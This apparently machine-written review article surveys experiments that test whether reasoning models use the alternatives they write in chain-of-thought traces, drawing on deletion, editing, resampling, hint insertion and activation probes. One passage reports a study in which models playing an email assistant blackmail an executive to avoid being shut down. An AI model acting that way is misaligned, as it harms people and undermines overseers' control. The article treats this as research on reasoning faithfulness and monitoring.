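| Branch, except paragraphs that discuss only first moves or only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

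Restoring only the shallow paragraphs undid nearly all of the effect. The models still almost always made the same move without the paragraphs that considered a move together with the reply to it or looked further ahead. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest assessment of each candidate move drives the choice.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because restoring a paragraph about a move also restores the move's name. When the whole branch is removed, the trace mostly discusses other moves, and a model that has to answer immediately may pick one of those. Restoring only the move's coordinates, without any assessment, would show how much of the effect comes from the name.

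The restored paragraphs can also contain the results of deeper analysis. A model might look five moves ahead, find that a move wins and then write that the move "looks strong". That remark counts as shallow because it mentions only a first move, so the result of the analysis remains even when the analysis itself is deleted.

Deleting rejected moves to test their effect raises a similar difficulty. By the time a model chooses a move, its argument for that move may already include what was wrong with the others. If deleting a rejected branch doesn't change the chosen move, the model no longer needs that text to state its choice, but the branch may still have been why it considered other moves.

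Even with the chosen branch removed, the models repeated their original move in 40% to 68% of turns. The opening description of the board stayed in the trace, and it often included a scan for threats that could point to the same move. These results come from one small game, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

### Why an undeveloped candidate can still matter

Despite these doubts, the game suggests that a model can use a candidate without developing it. The model may name moves to form a shortlist, then choose among them by looking quickly at each position. A trace full of undeveloped moves could then reflect a working method, even though it resembles an abandoned search.

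To measure the value of this shortlist, Chen and colleagues compared the myopic rule, which chooses among the moves named in the trace, with a rule that applies the same heuristic to every legal move. Limiting the choice to the shortlist improved the predictions, most of all for models that named few moves. The researchers infer that proposing candidates is the decisive step for these models.

Part of that improvement is automatic. The researchers had excluded turns in which the chosen move was missing from the tree, so the shortlist always contained the right answer. If a model names three moves on a board with 30 empty cells, a random guess from the shortlist is right one time in three, compared with one in 30 for the whole board. This advantage shrinks as the list grows, however the model uses the list. The deletion results are better evidence that the written candidates matter, though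 they can't show whether the effect comes from a move's name or its assessment.

### Letting the model continue after a deletion

A model that has to answer immediately gives a dropped branch little chance to show any influence. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, let the model keep reasoning instead. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B on competition mathematics, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark where failed branches began. From each trace they made one version that stopped just after a failed branch and another that stopped just before it. A third version replaced the branch with a short summary. The model then completed each version eight times:

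| Model and branch | Accuracy with the branch | With a summary | Without the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

An abandoned branch can evidently affect the answer through the reasoning that follows it. For R1, summarizing the failed attempt worked nearly as well as deleting it, so the full text seems to have done more harm than a reminder that the attempt had failed.

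These figures can't show that dropped branches do harm on average. A model's accuracy just before a branch is its average accuracy over everything it might write next, so the continuations that raise the chance of success must balance those that lower it. Feng and colleagues took their branches from traces that ended in wrong answers, so they were likely to pick branches that lowered it. Repeating the test on branches from correct traces would show how much of the gain comes from this selection.

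They also compared 16 traces per question from ten models, which controls for differences in difficulty between questions. For every model, traces with a larger share of steps in failed branches were wrong more often. But these branches include approaches the model worked through and refuted, so the result isn't specific to unexplored alternatives.

### Editing single steps

Deleting a whole branch can't show which of its sentences mattered. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each sentence by how much it changes the model's confidence in its final answer. The method alters the numbers in a sentence by up to 3, or deletes the sentence if it has none, and measures the change by forced answering.

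They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier text intact and once with its numbers altered as well. Let $y^*$ be the final answer, $s$ the sentence, $s'$ its altered version, $C$ the earlier text and $C'$ that text with altered numbers. The True-Thinking Score is

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big|+\big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big).$$

Altering a sentence while the other text is intact shows whether the model needs that sentence when it has everything else, and doing so while the other text is altered shows whether the sentence can lead the model to the answer when the rest is unreliable. If altering the sentence lowers confidence from 90% to 70% with the intact text and from 30% to 20% with the altered text, the score is 0.15.

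Zhao and colleagues call sentences with scores of 0.005 or less decorative, because the model writes them but hardly uses them. On MATH competition problems, nearly 60% of sentences from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME problems, only 2.3% of sentences from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored above 0.7.

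Most of the low-scoring sentences were calculations, but the researchers' categories also include alternative routes, which they identify by phrases such as "another way". In one example, a model finding the area of a quadrilateral suggests splitting it into two triangles, then adds their areas and confirms its earlier result. The suggestion scored below 0.005, which is understandable because the model already had the answer.

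The score is less informative about an alternative that appears before the model has found an answer. In the invented trace on 4, 7, 8 and 8, the model first writes 8 ÷ 8 = 1 without using it. If the model were forced to answer at that point, it would probably have no solution, whether the line gave the result as 1 or 3. The line could therefore score close to zero even though it is the first step of the correct solution. The same problem applies to "We could also try induction", because any benefit would appear only after the model tried induction.

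Redundancy can also hide a step's influence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, from April 2026, reports that changing one step rarely had a meaningful effect. Its researchers attribute this to models recovering the answer from other steps. Zhao and colleagues found that Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH after they removed the lowest-scoring half of its sentences. Many of those sentences were therefore unnecessary once the rest of the trace existed, though some may have helped the model write the rest.

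#### How much the task matters

Other editing experiments suggest that models rely on their written steps much more on some tasks than on others. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning traces that ended in correct answers, corrupted one step, cut the trace there and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small and older model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Errors spread less in a model distilled from R1.

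Editing a step can also exaggerate how much a model normally relies on it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared two ways of changing a step in Qwen3-4B's reasoning. Editing the text switched the answer in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the model's internal representation of the step, without changing the words, switched it to the predicted answer in 76.9%. Both figures are high, so on these problems the model did use most of what it wrote. But each fact in these problems feeds into the next, and no later step depends in this way on an alternative that the model drops.

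### Inserting a correct solution

If models drop good alternatives only because they never see where those alternatives lead, then showing them the complete solution should help. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (July 2025) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both distilled from R1, and DeepScaleR-1.5B. The researchers split the models' reasoning traces on the 2024 AIME into thoughts at the words "alternatively" and "wait". After each thought, they inserted the correct solution and answer, introduced by "Alternatively," so that it would look like the model's own writing.

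All the models often kept reasoning after they reached the solution, and they frequently doubted or discarded it. On one problem, DeepScaleR almost always gave a wrong final answer even though the solution appeared in its trace. In another case, a model accepted the answer only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, when it wrote that "the initial calculation of 315 might be correct" given the time it had. The researchers saw only two cases where a model settled into consistently accepting the solution.

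They mainly measured how many tokens followed the insertion, so the study gives no overall rate of rejection. A model that keeps writing may also be checking the inserted argument, which is reasonable when the argument is unfamiliar. In Li and colleagues' traces, Qwen3-8B rarely returned to its own correct solution after moving on, but most of these traces still ended with the right answer.

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues found the same resistance in a larger project, *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (October 2026). They inserted hints when Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking got stuck on olympiad and AIME problems. In early runs, the model often stopped reasoning at once or began its next paragraph with a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" and went back to its own approach. They then rewrote the hints in the model's style and blocked such words for 200 tokens. The model used the hints more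 after these changes, but on 370 of 2,500 problems it ignored or contradicted every hint until the budget ran out.

Models do respond to some inserted text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three reasoning models on 45,000 samples and found that hints placed in the trace reliably changed their answers. A hint may be easier to follow than a full solution to a hard problem, because the model also has to understand the solution.

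The models also probably don't reject solutions because they detect tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Without a warning, the models detected changes no better than chance, and with a warning they usually did only slightly better. More likely, the model treats the solution as one more suggestion. If so, a model may drop a sound alternative because it can't identify it as sound, and making the model write more about that alternative won't necessarily help.

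### Resampling the continuation

A single trace shows only one of the many ways a model could have continued. If a researcher deletes a sentence and the answer changes, the model might have changed its answer anyway on a second attempt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that researchers should instead compare whole distributions. They cut a trace just before a sentence, have the model continue 100 times and keep the continuations that begin with something different in meaning. The importance of the sentence is

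$$I(s)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid s\text{ replaced})\,\big\|\,p(A\mid s\text{ kept})\big),$$

where $A$ is the model's final response. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

The model may bring a removed idea back later. If "try induction" disappears from one paragraph and returns in the next, the answers will look alike even if induction was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they must resample before an idea stops returning, and call this count its resilience. A stricter version of the importance score uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

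They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. In traces from four open models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

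The stricter score for plans will be high partly because of how it is defined, since a continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail. The result on self-preservation doesn't have this weakness, and it shows that a sentence can read like a motive but have little effect on the outcome.

#### Natural and artificial insertions

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to test inserted text. They wanted the model to express doubts, ethical concerns or a wish to try something else, as in "So maybe a different approach." Some of these sentences were handwritten or taken from other traces. For the others, they had the model continue the trace repeatedly until it produced a sentence with the desired meaning.

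Inserting sentences from outside the trace changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences resampled from the model itself had much larger effects, and some stopped blackmail entirely. A model continues from whatever text it is given, so identical words would have the same effect whoever wrote them. The resampled sentences worked better because they fitted the context. When an inserted sentence has little effect, it may therefore only be because the researchers chose an awkward one.

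On MATH problems, 32.3% of resampled sentences had no effect on the text just after them, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones. The reverse was true in the blackmail scenario, where 11.4% of resampled sentences and 24.5% of handwritten ones had no effect. This makes the poor fit of inserted text a less convincing explanation for the AIME results, although a complete solution is a much bigger interruption than one sentence.

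What a model writes can push it towards an answer through many small influences. In one experiment, researchers chose 40 MMLU questions on which a misleading hint affected a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They took traces that never mentioned the hint and moved progressively longer parts of them to a prompt without the hint. The longer the part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so one of these influences can be a failure to reconsider.

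### What each test can show about a dropped alternative

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, then an immediate answer | Whether the model still needs the text to state its answer | Influence on reasoning it has already written |
| Deletion, then more reasoning | Whether the text makes later success more or less likely | The average effect, if the traces come only from failures |
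| Editing | Whether the answer depends on details in the text | The value of a suggestion that the model has not yet tried |
| Insertion | Whether the model can use an alternative it receives | The effect of an alternative it would have raised itself |
| Resampling | How naming the alternative changes the range of answers | Small effects, unless there are many samples |

The same alternative can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a model tries coordinates on a geometry problem, finds the algebra too messy and solves it with similar triangles instead. Deleting the coordinate attempt when the model is about to give its final answer would not change the answer. Resampling from just before the attempt might show that it led the model to similar triangles, or that it only delayed the model in finding them.

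The most useful way to test the effect of an unexplored alternative is to compare continuations from just before the model names it. A researcher could start one set with the alternative and the other with something else the model might naturally have written, then measure how often each set reaches the right answer and how often the model returns to the idea. Macar and colleagues' method allows this, but they applied it to sentence types such as plans and expressions of doubt, without singling out alternatives that the model later drops.

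Such a test would require many continuations. If naming an alternative raised accuracy from 60% to 65%, a researcher would need about 1,500 continuations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 of each, only a change of about 14 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance, so the effect of a single passing remark could easily be missed.

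## Has the model already chosen its answer when it lists alternatives?

In the four-in-a-row experiment, deleting the largest rejected branch almost never changed the model's move. The model may have chosen its move before it wrote about the others, in which case the alternatives would be post-hoc reasoning and developing them further would make little difference. To test this, researchers estimate which answer a model would give at each point in its trace and check whether that answer later changes.

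### How researchers estimate when an answer is settled

In forced answering, researchers cut the trace after each sentence or paragraph in turn and record the model's immediate answer. On a multiple-choice question, they can also record the probability of each letter. The result is a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_n$, where $A_0$ comes before any reasoning and $A_n$ comes after all of it. The last change follows step

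$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}.$$

If the forced answers are C, C, B, C, D, D, D, the last change is from C to D, and the reasoning after the first D did not change the answer. This change can be identified as the last only in hindsight, because the model might still have changed its answer again after the first D.

A probe works without interrupting the model. The model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. Researchers collect activations from many traces, label them with the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, and train the probe to predict that label. They then run the probe on new traces to see how early it can predict the final answer.

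The activations at a single token often reveal little about the answer. For this reason, *Reasoning Theater* used an attention probe, which draws on every token so far and learns which ones to rely on. In simplified form, if $h_i$ is the list of activations at token $i$, the probe computes

$$a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}},\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_i a_i h_i\Big).$$

The attention probe's trained parameters are $q$, which determines how much each token counts, and $W$, which turns the weighted average into probabilities for options A to D. The probe predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in R1's traces on MMLU, compared with 32% for a probe that read one token at a time.

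### Recall questions and harder questions

*Reasoning Theater*, from March 2026, studied two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It compared the attention probe and forced answering with a monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor read each trace up to a given point and named the option the text was heading towards, or answered "N/A" if the text gave no sign. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model is writing as though the question were still open. The researchers call such text performative.

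On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the first step of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To compare the two tests, the researchers measured how much faster one method's accuracy rose than the other's over the course of a trace. A value near 0 means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe's accuracy improved:

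| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B than for R1. GPT-OSS-120B's value on GPQA-Diamond is about half its value on MMLU, while R1's two values are further apart.

How easy a question is also depends on the model. In the smallest model distilled from R1 (1.5 billion parameters), the probe started near chance on MMLU and became accurate mainly in the second half of the trace. A large model can recall a fact that a small one has to work out. Stronger models may therefore settle on an answer early for problems that R1 had to reason through, but the study did not test any of the strongest models of late 2026.

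The clearest example of performative text is R1's trace on a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability the probe gave option B did not change.

There may be other reasons why R1 wrote this way. The prompt told it to analyse the question step by step, so some of the review was what the researchers had asked for. The question also supplied the options, so we can learn little from these results about alternatives that a model comes up with itself, such as using induction in a proof.

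The monitor's instructions also made the model appear to settle on an answer late in the text. The monitor had to treat a review of the options as neutral and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. This is sensible, because describing an option doesn't mean favouring it, but any trace that begins with a review will seem undecided during the review.

### Reconsideration in confident traces

If a model has already settled on an answer, phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" may be part of the performance. *Reasoning Theater* tested this on MMLU by having the monitor mark every step at which a trace reconsidered earlier reasoning, reached a new insight or backtracked. The researchers then separated out the traces in which the probe started at 90% confidence or higher and never fell below that level. These made up 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS-120B's 514. The table gives the number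 of marked points per step:

| | R1, confident throughout | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, confident throughout | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| New insight | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

R1 reached such a point about once every 50 steps (a rate of 0.020) when it was confident throughout and once every 22 steps (0.045) otherwise. This suggests that reconsideration often reflects real uncertainty. The researchers go further in their abstract, writing that these points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The rates do not support that wording, because R1's overall rate of 0.038 means that roughly 15% of the marked points must have come from traces that were confident throughout.

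The other group also includes traces without any large shift. A trace in which the probe's confidence rose smoothly from 85% to 99% would not count as confident throughout, even though the leading answer never changed.

If reconsideration were closely linked to changes in the model's answer, it would come just before or after a change in the probe's reading. The researchers looked for changes of 20% in the leading answer's probability and checked the surrounding 10 steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as at other times, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 59% of cases compared with 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no such link, and GPT-OSS-120B reconsidered less often after a shift. The results also varied substantially with the size of the window and of the shift, and the researchers concluded that there was no consistent pattern. A "wait" therefore makes it somewhat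 more likely that the model hasn't settled on an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is changing at that moment.

### After the first written answer

On mathematics problems, a simpler marker is the point where an answer first appears in the trace. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including R1 and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers collected 3,427 traces per model on five sets of competition problems and used a language model to find every line with a candidate answer. People checked a sample of these candidates and judged that 94% were correctly identified.

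The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. In over 90% of cases, the next candidate was either another correct answer or the same wrong answer. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of cases.

Most alternatives that appear after the first answer therefore serve as checks, and few replace it. But every model produced more than half of its tokens before its first answer, and the study doesn't show whether the approaches named in those tokens were part of a real search, because it tracks answers and a model can try and drop several methods before it reaches one.

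Kang and colleagues also found that the models stated more candidate answers on easier problems, where they needed the extra checks least. Training may be one reason. They trained two ordinary models on traces cut after the first candidate or after the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. The longer traces raised accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of it from better first answers. Text that adds little to a trace can therefore still help a model trained on it.

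A written answer may come well after the model could have given the same answer if asked. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for that earlier point by forcing an answer after every sentence. With Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, the answer changed in only 32% of cases on average, and about 760 tokens followed the last change. These averages combine four very different tasks:

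| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 98.8% | 856 |

Qwen3-4B almost always kept its initial choice when selecting a tool, but on mathematics problems it changed its answer about three-quarters of the time. The claim that models decide early is therefore much better supported for tool selection than for mathematics.

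The figures in the table also leave out short-lived changes. The researchers smoothed each series so that an answer counted only if it lasted several sentences, which reduced the average number of changes on mathematics problems from 7.2 to 1.6. The token counts appear to cover only traces whose answer changed at least once, which for tool choice would be about 12 of 1,000 traces.

A stable answer can still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Datta and colleagues found that the answer never changed in 49% of traces, but accuracy was only 5%. Many of those unchanging answers must therefore have been wrong. In such cases, an alternative that the model named and dropped could have been the right one.

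### Answers that are readable before any reasoning

Researchers can also probe for the answer before the trace begins. In March 2026, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. These chat models reason step by step when prompted but were not trained as reasoning models. They answered yes-or-no questions on four topics, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

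The researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just after "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The more closely a new question's activations point in the direction of $w$, the more likely the model is to end with "yes". The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. On logical deduction, where reasoning raised accuracy most on average, it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

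A probe might pick up something that merely accompanies the answer, so Cox and colleagues tried to change the answer by steering. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of $w$ to the activations:

$$\tilde x_t=x_t+\alpha w.$$

Steering often turned a correct "no" into "yes" or the reverse, more often than steering equally hard in a random direction. The reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. After steering on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, one trace called him a basketball player and so drew the wrong conclusion. Other traces stated true facts and then gave an answer that contradicted them.

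The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly altered the choice of the last word. The researchers acknowledge this and leave it to future work to test steering that stops before the answer. The contradictory traces could have come from this direct effect or from a change in the reasoning. An invented fact near the start of a trace is better evidence that the direction affects the reasoning, because it appears before the answer.

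Steering GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model the researchers tested, produced a negligible flip rate compared with the random-direction baseline. The probe was also considerably weaker than on the chat models for every task except anachronisms, where its AUC still exceeded 0.9, but steering failed on that task too. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out their answers largely within the trace and depend less on an early choice. Steering at one layer may also be too crude for this model. In either case, the strongest evidence for answers chosen in advance comes from small chat models and can't be carried over to reasoning models.

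### Whether a probe detects a decision or the next word

When a model compares several candidates in its chain of thought, its activations just before each candidate's name must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that seems to detect a decision for option B may therefore only be detecting that the next word is "B".

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raised this objection in November 2026 and built a test for it. They used a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers, all presented in the same way so that nothing on the surface gave the right one away. In each correct solution, they found the first place where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At that position, they trained two probes of the same design. One predicted the candidate that the model was about to name, and the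 other predicted the final answer:

| Model | Candidate about to be named (chance level) | Final answer (chance level) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The chance levels differ because the candidate about to be named is always a wrong one, so there is one fewer to choose from. To compare the probes fairly, the researchers subtracted the chance level from each:

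$$\Delta=(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{next}}-\mathrm{chance}_{\text{next}})-(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{final}}-\mathrm{chance}_{\text{final}}).$$

For Qwen3.5-4B, the difference is about 70 percentage points. The probe detected a great deal of information in the activations about the next name and hardly any about the final answer.

They also used the probe to predict the final answer as Qwen3.5-4B approached its conclusion. The probe was right 18% of the time, about the level of chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion. Its accuracy rose to 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before. A researcher who measured only at that last position might have taken the probe's high accuracy as evidence of a decision.

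The probe could have missed a final answer that the activations encoded in some other form. To check its sensitivity, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right candidate to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy from 22% to 32%, so the probe could detect even a weak signal of this kind. But the model may represent its own answers in a completely different way.

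The researchers also ran an experiment they describe as exploratory, in which they replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. Qwen3.5-4B then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. This suggests that which candidate the model names at a given moment may have little to do with its final answer. The experiment does not show how the model chooses that answer, and the researchers had not set a threshold in advance for how small an effect would count as no effect.

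#### Where the objection does not apply

The puzzle gave the models little opportunity to choose an answer early. Llama-3.1-8B scored no better than chance when it had to answer without reasoning, so there was probably no early answer for a probe to find. On MMLU, by contrast, a model can often recall the answer at once.

Han and colleagues therefore ran a second test with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on MMLU. They used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* and looked only at positions where the next option the trace mentioned was not the final answer. This time the result was reversed. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the next-option probe beat its own by 23. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above its baseline before the trace had mentioned any option, when it couldn't have been copying a letter from the text.

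The probe also tracked the model's choice rather than the correct answer. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to R1's trace on the "New World Order". If the probe had been detecting the coming option, its reading should have moved from A to B to C to D as R1 went through them, but it stayed on B through all three reviews. The objection is also weaker against the probes of Cox and colleagues, which read the activations before the first word of the reasoning. That word usually begins a factual statement rather than the name of an option.

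Forced answering avoids the problem in its original form, since the model can't go on to name the next candidate. But the candidate it was discussing when it was stopped could still influence its answer. For example, a model stopped in the middle of a paragraph about B might answer B for that reason. This might explain some of the brief changes that Datta and colleagues smoothed away.

Nobody yet knows why the two tests by Han and colleagues gave opposite results. The tests used different models, tasks, positions and probe designs. The researchers tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzle, so they had no valid comparison. Until someone makes that comparison, a study that probes a trace full of named candidates should report how well the same probe predicts the next name.

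### An early leaning and a settled choice

Even a probe that passes this test shows only that an answer is readable. Further reasoning, including any alternatives the model lists, could still change that answer, or the model might give the same answer whatever it wrote next. The probe's reading can look the same in both cases.

*Reasoning Theater* gives an example in which R1 leaned strongly towards one answer and then changed it. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe predicted option B from the start, which would have been correct in Python 2. As R1 went through the choices, the probe's confidence in B rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered how Python 3 differs, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction moved to the correct answer. Someone who looked only at the 90% reading could have concluded that R1 had already settled on B and that the rest of its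 reasoning was performance.

Such reversals should occur even if the probe is well calibrated, because about one in ten answers to which it assigns 90% confidence will not be the final one. On MMLU, stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens, so high readings there were mostly reliable.

In the March 2026 study, too, reasoning could change the chat models' early answers. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, the models changed their answers in 52% to 78% of cases on anachronisms, one of the two tasks on which the probes were nearly perfect. The researchers describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model can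 give it without reasoning but will often abandon it when the reasoning points elsewhere.

#### When the first guess conflicts with the reasoning

On hard mathematics problems, a model's first guess is usually wrong, and reasoning usually replaces it. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made models answer each question 64 times without reasoning and took the most common answer as the guess. On the 2024 AIME, R1's guess was right on 3.3% of the problems and its answer after reasoning on 76.7%. QwQ-32B went from 0% to 73.3%. On most of these problems, the models can't have settled on their final answers before reasoning.

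The guess may still affect the trace. R1's traces were longer when its guess was far from its final answer than when it was close, by 24% on AIME and 42% on a set of logic puzzles. Question difficulty could explain this, since harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces. But in the tasks that the researchers examined in more detail, models reached their first answer at about the same point however far off the guess was, and the extra length came afterwards.

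Dang and colleagues then removed the question from the input of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as soon as the trace reached its first answer. The reasoning after that point became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy changed little. They argue that a model looks back at the question, forms its guess again and starts to doubt a sound result. But removing the question also leaves the model with nothing to check its answer against, so the shorter traces don't show that the guess alone caused the extra reasoning.

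If the researchers are right, the model sometimes reconsiders because its written reasoning has reached a different answer from its early guess, and the early guess keeps it from accepting the new answer. This would be the reverse of post-hoc reasoning, in which the text justifies the early guess. A trace could therefore name several alternatives after the model has solved the problem.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives a small example of a leaning that may have lasted until late in the response. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo read the model's activations with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk"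 for five of six responses that went on to recommend driving, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text.

Six responses are a small sample, and the oracle was unreliable. When it read the passage in which the model recommended driving, it answered "drive" in only three of the six cases. Its accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. For responses that recommended walking, it identified the recommendation in 11 of 16 cases when Jo asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked an open question.

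To tell a leaning from a settled choice, researchers have to give the model a reason to change its answer. They could resample the continuation and count how often it ends with another answer, or insert a good argument for a rival option and see whether the model switches. If the choice is settled, the answer should stay the same in both tests. None of the probe studies of reasoning models described here combined an early reading with such a test on the same traces.

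### When it makes sense to check rejected options

Going through alternatives can be worthwhile even after the model has settled on an answer, because it might catch an error. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so in these measurements it looks the same as a check that could never have found one. Whether a check was worth making depends on how likely the answer was to be wrong, how likely the check was to reveal an error if there was one, and how much computation it took.

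Kang and colleagues provide figures for a rough estimate. They used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer and compared the results with full traces:

| Test | Accuracy, stopped | Accuracy, full | Tokens, stopped | Tokens, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 2,912 | 5,755 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17,664 | 22,998 |

On MATH-500, the later text used about 2,800 tokens per problem and added 3 correct answers per 100 problems, or roughly 95,000 tokens for each extra correct answer. The AIME figure was similar, at about 92,000. Stopped traces used only about 3,100 tokens per correct answer on MATH-500 and 27,000 on the AIME. Checking therefore took about 31 times as many tokens per correct answer as a first solution on the easy problems and 3.4 times as many on the hard ones. The detector sometimes stops a trace too early, so the true benefit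 of checking is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

A model can also have good reason to keep its early answer when its reasoning disagrees. Cox and colleagues point out that a model with high initial confidence may do better to return to its first answer than to follow a flawed argument to its end. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the first answer is right 95% of the time, the written reasoning is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the first answer is right with probability

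$$\frac{0.95\times0.20}{0.95\times0.20+0.05\times0.80}\approx 0.83.$$

A model should keep its first answer if that answer is reliable enough, even when its reasoning disagrees. If the first answer is right only 55% of the time, the disagreement lowers the probability that it is correct to 23%, and the model should follow the reasoning. A recall question on MMLU may resemble the first case. R1's guess on an AIME problem is almost always wrong, so it should follow its reasoning there.

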